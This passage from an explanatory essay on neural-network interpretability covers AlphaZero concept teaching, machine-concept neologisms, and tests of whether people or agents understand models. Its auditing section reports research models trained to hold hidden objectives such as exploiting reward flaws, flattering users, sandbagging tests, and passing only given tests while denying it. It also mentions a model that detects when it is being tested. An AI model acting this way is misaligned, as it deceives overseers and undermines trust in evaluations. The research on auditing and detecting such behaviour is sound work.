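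AlphaZero's network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure then explores how the game might continue. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept is a direction in the network's activation space, and looked for directions that could explain why AlphaZero preferred one continuation to another. Let z⁺ₜ be the activation pattern after t moves of the continuation it chose, and z⁻ₜ the pattern after t moves of one it rejected. They looked for the list of numbers v with the smallest total size, ignoring signs, such that

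v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

A list of zeros would satisfy this as it stands, so the calculation also needs some minimum gap between the two sides.

Suppose there are three units and the gap has to be at least 1. The chosen pattern minus the rejected one is (2, 0, −1) after one move and (2, 0, 1) after two. The smallest v that works is (0.5, 0, 0). Unit 1 was higher in the chosen continuation both times, but unit 3 was lower once and higher once, so its weight in v is 0. Keeping v small removes whatever is not needed to explain the choice. For plans that *avoid* something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

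They then filtered the concepts for novelty. They recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's own games and the same number from human games. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games 7,857. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its vector more accurately from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, however many directions they used. Passing this test is evidence that a concept plays a larger part in AlphaZero's games, but it doesn't show that people lack the concept. A plan that grandmasters know well but rarely get to use might also pass.

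The researchers also filtered the concepts for *teachability*. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the final version in positions where the concept applied. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For the concepts they plotted, it improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples brought it to a level that would have taken at least 10,000 rounds of self-play training to reach.

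The teachability step removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts, and the novelty scores removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates. The 97.6 per cent figure depends on the rule for choosing the student, and many of the rejected candidates may have been familiar or have applied to only one position. Some may have been impossible for people to learn, but nobody tried to teach them. We therefore can't tell from the study how common alien concepts are, even in chess.

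### Teaching four grandmasters

The human students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world championship titles. Each was taught three or four concepts. For each concept, they tried about four puzzles, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then tried four different ones. They got no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move.

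| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, provoking a pawn advance, and then to the grandmaster's square. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn advance weakens the enemy king enough for AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen several moves later and still come out ahead. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

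The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too low given their own counts. Scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If the 13 concepts are treated as separate measurements, the standard error must be at least 0.32. The improvement would still be unlikely to arise by chance, though the 13 results come from only four people and so are not really independent.

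A bigger problem is that there was no control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, although the researchers had compared the student network with one trained on random positions. They acknowledge that the puzzles may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves, but reply that players this good do so anyway. That is plausible, but a control group could have answered the question. The 2023 version concluded that AlphaZero's knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp", while the 2025 version more cautiously describes the teaching as a proof of concept.

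The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero, which is not quite the same as understanding it. After the teaching, some grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. In one drawn position, AlphaZero picked a move that forced the draw at once. The grandmaster understood why, but called it "practically definitely a wrong move", because other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent chances to make mistakes. AlphaZero learned by playing an opponent as strong as itself, so it had no reason to prefer those moves.

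Schut and colleagues suspect that many of the differences lie in how AlphaZero weighs familiar ideas. For example, it often values space and active pieces above material, and readily switches from one side of the board to the other. If so, the grandmasters were learning new combinations of concepts they already had, which is easier than learning something with no human counterpart. Even so, one grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about giving up a pawn to gain space missed its move in a later puzzle on the same theme.

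The researchers add that some concepts may be intrinsically hard for people, partly because AlphaZero can calculate much further ahead. A player might understand the idea of a risky queen move but be unable to tell whether it is safe in a given position. She would then need a computer to work out where the idea applies.

The researchers used the network's internal states to choose the puzzles, but the grandmasters never saw any activations. They learned from the moves, much as Churchland thinks people acquire any prototype. A grandmaster who has learned one of these concepts can anticipate some of AlphaZero's moves and perhaps explain their purpose, without needing a description of the vector behind the puzzles. The researchers did need that description to select the puzzles in this way.

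### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters also learned their concepts without names. The researchers found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them, and described one only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words for such concepts. They argue that a familiar label encourages people to assume the machine's concept matches their own. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept *sentiment_M*, with the M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

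One objection is that people could describe these concepts at length using words they already have. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible for any concept, but argue that it would be cumbersome, like having to describe a house every time one wanted to mention it. This concession weakens the claim in their title, because if a long description is always available, the existing vocabulary is adequate, though inconvenient.

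Still, the inconvenience of lacking a word matters, because people can consider only about four variables together. A chess player who has the word "fork" can treat a simultaneous attack on two pieces as a single item and combine it with others. Without the word, or at least the concept, she would have to keep track of the attacker, both targets and the possible replies separately. A new word might therefore help people reason about a machine concept they have already learned, though it wouldn't teach them the concept.

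Hewitt and colleagues give a language model a new word by adding an entry to the table that turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, called its *embedding*. They train the new embedding and keep the model's existing weights fixed. The training uses preference data, in which each example pairs a reply that fits the concept with one that does not. They adjust the embedding until the word makes the model favour replies that fit. People can then use the word in ordinary prompts.

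They made one word that controlled the length of the model's replies and another that made them more varied. Both teach a human concept to the machine. Only their third word, *good_M*, teaches a machine concept to people. It stands for the model's own standard of a good reply, and they used it to find out what sort of reply the model rates highly. Their demonstration is therefore stronger evidence about instructing a model than about learning from one.

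### Whether control amounts to having the concept

Hewitt and colleagues say that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. Being able to control a model with a word doesn't amount to understanding the concept either. Suppose a word's embedding has two numbers, a and b, and the model's replies have 200 + 50a − 30b words. Training a word for "about 120 words" could produce (−1, 1) or (−1.6, 0), since both give 120. If raising b also makes the replies blunter, only the first embedding changes the model's tone. Someone who checked only the length would think the two embeddings meant the same thing.

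A person who types *good_M* into a prompt is in much the same position as Lucie when she tries different incomes in a copy of SmartCredit. The person gets the kind of reply the model prefers but may have no idea what the next one will be like. To have the concept, they would need to recognise good_M replies and know roughly what would make a reply better or worse by that standard.

One way to help her is to ask the model what the word means. Some of the same researchers did this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). For instance, they trained one word on incorrect answers, and the model defined it as a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers. To check such definitions, they replaced the word in a prompt with its definition and measured whether the model behaved the same way.

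This is a sensible test of whether the definition works on the *model*. But they also found what they call machine-only synonyms, words that seem unrelated to the concept to a human reader but have a similar effect on the model. A definition can therefore pass the test without helping a person understand the concept, just as a garbled description could still help a natural language autoencoder rebuild an activation pattern.

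A new word may be more useful as a source of examples. With *good_M*, anyone can get the model to produce hundreds of replies that meet its standard and compare them with ordinary ones. That is far more practice than the grandmasters got from a handful of puzzles per concept. Someone who learned to tell the two kinds of reply apart would have acquired at least part of the concept, even if they couldn't define it. Failing to learn the difference would not show that the concept was alien, because a better explanation or more practice might still work.

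## Testing whether someone understands a network

Schut and colleagues tested the grandmasters' understanding of AlphaZero's concepts with new puzzles, rather than asking whether they felt they understood. This was wise, because people are poor judges of how much they understand. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In experiments published in 2002, they asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, and then to write out step by step how the devices work. People tended to lower their ratings after trying.

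Someone who has just read a list of feature labels could easily have the same illusion about a network. Even if she says the network makes sense, a tester still has to find out what she can do.

A tester could show Lucie twenty mortgage applicants with their SmartCredit scores and ask her to predict the score of another. He could also ask her how an applicant's score would change if the bank left out one fact or disconnected a unit. Or he could plant a fault, perhaps by training the network to mark down anyone born in March, and see whether she finds it. People may do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Someone who has memorised all eight outputs of the musk deer network will predict every output correctly, but she won't know what happens if an engineer disconnects hidden unit 2.

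### People predicting apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people in all, on whether seeing a model's workings helps people predict its outputs and catch its errors. The model was a linear regression that estimated the prices of New York apartments by adding up fixed amounts for features such as floor area and bathrooms. It had no hidden units, so its workings were much simpler than a neural network's.

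Everyone who had a model's help saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions. The model used two features for some people and eight for others, and only some people could see the amounts it added. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw the workings of the eight-feature model were the worst, behind even the people who saw no workings.

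The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the $350,000 figure had the information they needed to spot the mistake, yet they corrected it less than people who couldn't see the figure. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new people and lower prices.

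The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms. In the last experiment, they told some participants which apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the workings almost disappeared. Results were also better in an experiment where people estimated the prices themselves before seeing the model. So seeing the workings may have been harmful only when people didn't know where to look.

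The participants were members of the public paid a few dollars to work online, and professional engineers might have done better. But they had a complete and accurate account of a very simple model, and having that account made them better at one test and worse at another.

### Predicting a model that has a secret rule

Many recent tests use AI agents instead of people. As Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench*, human testers have to be available, and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer. An agent's score indicates whether a description contains something a capable reader can use, but it doesn't show whether a person could use it.

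In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model to follow secret rules. A model might receive ten facts about a car and decide whether to buy it, using a rule that depended on one to four of them. An agent saw ten of the model's decisions and had to predict others. Some agents also received the output of a tool for interpreting the model's internals, computed on the same ten cases.

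The researchers also varied how the models explained themselves. Some models learned to give the true reason for each decision, some learned to give a false one, and some had no training in giving reasons. This table shows the percentage of new decisions that the agents predicted correctly:

| Extra information for the agent | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
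| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

When a model gave true reasons, asking the model worked at least as well as using any tool. What a model writes about its reasoning is easy to get and often useful evidence, but it can omit or misstate what produced the answer.

Relevance patching scores each fact by how much it contributes to the model's answer. Only relevance patching and a simpler method of the same family helped reliably. To find out why, the researchers compared the tools' scores for individual facts. Whether a fact belonged to the secret rule accounted for over half of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores from the *logit lens*, which converts a model's intermediate activations into words. Nearly half of the variation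 in the logit lens's scores depended on which fact was being scored. The logit lens mostly showed that the model had encoded the car's colour or price, and very little about whether it had used them. Millière and Buckner's pond also carried information about the letters without using it.

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any such tool can help. Let I be the information that the tool's output carries about the model's next answer, beyond what the predictor already has from the examples, the new input and the model's stated reasons. Then the best achievable accuracy can rise by at most

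√(I/2)

where I is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If I is 0.02, for instance, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. Someone who has memorised all eight outputs of the musk deer network already knows the next answer, so I is 0 and the hidden units cannot improve her predictions at all. They would help her only if the tester asked about something else, such as the effects of damage.

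### Predicting the effect of a change

When researchers plant a rule in a model, they know the right answer, but models usually acquire their habits in less tidy ways. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looks for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 9, but the code picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the range is 2 to 11.

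The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused it.

The researchers collected many edits of this kind and measured their effects. They then gave other agents the original conversation and asked how likely a particular edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved the predictions, and this held for both models studied and for predictors from three different companies.

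The tools usually picked up both the concept that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but left out the connection between them. Among the edits that did change a model's behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that the concept caused the behaviour in only 0.6 per cent of cases. An agent that reads "parameter names" and "number range" still has to work out whether the names affected the range, which it could often guess from the conversation alone.

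The agents were not allowed to change any activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The finding therefore counts against reading activations as a way to discover causes, but not against the interventions that Millière and Buckner recommend. Karvonen and colleagues also leave open whether the connections are missing from the activations or the tools fail to detect them.

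For each published success of natural language autoencoders that was re-examined, a version of Claude could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The cases included English questions that got Russian answers and a model that reported 491 instead of 492. This makes the successes less impressive as discoveries. But a good guesser may produce several plausible causes, and the autoencoders' descriptions could still help someone choose which to check first.

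Finally, the researchers trained two models on the measured effects of edits. Each model learned to predict how edits would affect the other as well as the other learned to predict this for itself. Neither had special access to its own states that helped with the task. They improved through practice on behaviour and results, like the engineer who recognises an overfitted network from its scores.

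### Finding a planted objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested people with an *auditing game*. They trained a model with a hidden objective to exploit flaws in how training rewarded its answers. Four teams who had not been told the objective then investigated the model, and three found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

This is good evidence that people can find a planted objective, but the number of successful teams does not by itself show whether they needed the model's internal states, because teams can also learn from its behaviour and training data. When AI agents later investigated a model that had learned to exploit reward models, searching the training data was enough. But in another 2025 game, where auditors had to identify models that were deliberately doing badly on tests, access to behaviour alone was not enough.

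Sheshadri and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right.

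With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which did not use the model's internals, raised this to 58 per cent. It had a second AI model write the beginnings of many different texts for the model under investigation to continue. Tools that read or altered the internals raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average on the easiest models, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on the hardest.

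Results varied a great deal from case to case. In one set of 16 attempts, the agent discovered only once that a model was biased against AI regulation. It succeeded 8 times with a sparse autoencoder and 14 times with an activation oracle, but 15 times with a tool that only chose the first words of the model's replies.

The agents sometimes had the evidence and failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming competitions, which was a strong hint, yet the agents kept asking general questions about coding. They had an accurate description of part of the model's state but couldn't use it to work out what the model would do. Khalifa and colleagues would say that they had not grasped it. A more capable agent might have succeeded with the same description, so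 the low scores may partly reflect the limits of these agents, which ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models.

The results may also reflect how researchers make the test models. Training a model to have one odd habit can leave traces that make it unusually easy to find, such as a concept that is active even when nothing in the conversation suggests it. This may explain why the tools have done better on planted faults than on the natural behaviour that Karvonen and colleagues studied.

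The training can also damage a model in ways that make tools look worse. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the models with secret rules. The models followed their rules well but had become worse at ordinary conversation. When the researchers taught the same rules by a gentler method, the models recovered much of their ability. The logit lens also improved most on the models whose general abilities improved most. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to dismiss the logit lens based on its results with the original models.

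### When several explanations pass the same test

Suppose an explanation does pass. The tester might conclude that it is the right one, but a quite different explanation could have passed too.

To test an explanation of a network, researchers often treat it as an algorithm with intermediate steps. They find a mapping that pairs the network's hidden patterns with the values of those steps. They then replace the value of one step with its value for another input, make the matching change in the network, and check that the algorithm and the network give the same output. Passing many such checks seems to show that the network carries out those steps.

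The musk deer network flags animals that have hooves and do not swim. Here is an absurd account of how it does so. It first works out three things:

- p: whether an odd number of the three inputs (hooves, swims, fangs) are "yes"
- q: whether exactly one of "swims" and "fangs" is "yes"
- s: whether the animal swims

It infers that the animal has hooves if p and q differ, and flags the animal if it has hooves and s is "no".

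The eight kinds of animal produce eight different patterns in the hidden layer, so someone can write a table that pairs each pattern with values for p, q and s. For the deer, the values are no, yes and no. For the duck, all three are yes. If we give the deer the duck's value for p, its values become yes, yes and no. Since p and q now agree, the absurd account predicts that the network will not flag the animal. The table pairs these values with the pattern (0.5, 0.5), which belongs to a fanged animal without hooves that does not swim. This pattern gives an output total of 0, and the network does not flag the animal, as predicted. The account will pass every other check of this kind.

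This is possible because the table can pair any pattern with any values. The absurd account fails if each step has to correspond to one side of a straight line through activation space, because no straight line separates the patterns for which p is "yes" from those for which it is "no".

Sutter and colleagues show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that this problem is general, and that the test is uninformative if researchers place no restrictions on the mapping. Using non-linear mappings, they matched the predicted outputs more than 80 per cent of the time even in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

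Restricting the mapping to directions excludes absurd accounts, but the researcher can then miss information that the network encodes in a more complicated way.

Mechanistic explanations are *identifiable* if the evidence can single one out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues found that the evidence may not do this, because several algorithms can match the same network.

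Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless hold that a model's own explanation, in the sense of its internal computations over what it has learned, is unique. The two positions may be compatible, because a network goes through only one series of activations for a given input, but people can summarise that series in many ways. A tester can narrow the choice by asking for predictions about new kinds of damage, or by preferring short accounts that also explain other networks. The absurd account is weak on brevity, since it mentions fangs twice although they don't affect the result.

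### How precise an explanation has to be

A test's result also depends on how exact the answers must be. When Zhong and colleagues' secret rules depended on four facts, relevance patching raised the agents' score for naming the right facts from 34 to 57 out of 100, but the share of decisions they predicted correctly rose only from 57 to 61 per cent. The agents often learned which facts mattered but not where the dividing lines were.

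Such an explanation might be enough for Lucie if she only wants to know whether her address counted against her, but it wouldn't be enough if she wanted to know how much debt to pay off before applying again. A regulator, a manager who uses the scores and an engineer who has to fix the network would want to know other things.

This applies Vaintrob's point about precision to tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that more precision isn't always better, because an explanation that accounts for every digit also has to account for noise.

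How precision is measured also matters. Suppose one explanation of SmartCredit is off by 5 points for every applicant, while another is exactly right for 95 per cent of applicants and off by 100 points for the rest. Both have an average error of 5 points. A bank that wants to forecast its lending might be happy with either. A regulator looking for people the bank has treated unfairly should worry far more about the second, because the applicants it gets wrong may be those very people.

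Someone can also explain a network very precisely without explaining the product that contains it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that people mostly deal with whole systems, in which a model may use other software or work with other models. For example, AlphaZero combines its network with a search procedure, so a perfect account of the network would not fully explain AlphaZero's moves.

### What interpretability research should aim for

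Researchers disagree about which of these tests to aim for. The most ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer a network completely. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the hope is that researchers could then find and redesign the circuits responsible for dishonesty or bias. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was optimistic that something like an MRI scan for AI would be possible within five to ten years. He also expected benefits outside safety, such as helping lenders explain their decisions where the law requires it, or helping biologists understand patterns that a network has found in DNA.

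A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of work had failed to provide insight into how AI behaves, and that the field had started from a mistaken assumption. They noted that Google DeepMind had already given sparse autoencoders lower priority.

The claim that there has been no insight is too strong for small networks, because the circles in the clock network explain how it adds. The claim is harder to dismiss for large models. Neel Nanda, who worked on that explanation and now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead. He no longer sees a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

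Nanda's team still works on interpretability, but in late 2025 it announced a turn to what it calls *pragmatic interpretability*. Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures its progress on tasks that stand in for them. One of his examples is work at Anthropic on a model that could tell when it was being tested. Simply adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than complicated methods. The team's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or probing, and inventing new ones only when these fail.

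The forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this makes researchers do the work of studying a network's internals and still compete with easier methods that ignore them. The research that survives is then whatever scored well, whether or not anyone understood more as a result. The post gives natural language autoencoders as an example, since nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may be false. It urges researchers to commit either to understanding the network or to improving the score.

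A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that people can rarely predict how the most important discoveries will be used. Newton, for example, could not have justified his mechanics by predicting how it would change the world. The point is true, but it doesn't help decide which speculative research to support, and many projects with no obvious use turn out to have none. The team's approach does leave some room for curiosity, provided that researchers limit the time they spend and eventually check their findings on a practical task.

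The choice of task matters a great deal. If the task had been to predict the clock network's answers, someone who knew Nanda's explanation would have scored no better than someone who knew only the phrase "addition modulo 113". The explanation became more useful than the phrase only when the researchers began to remove frequencies from the network's activations.
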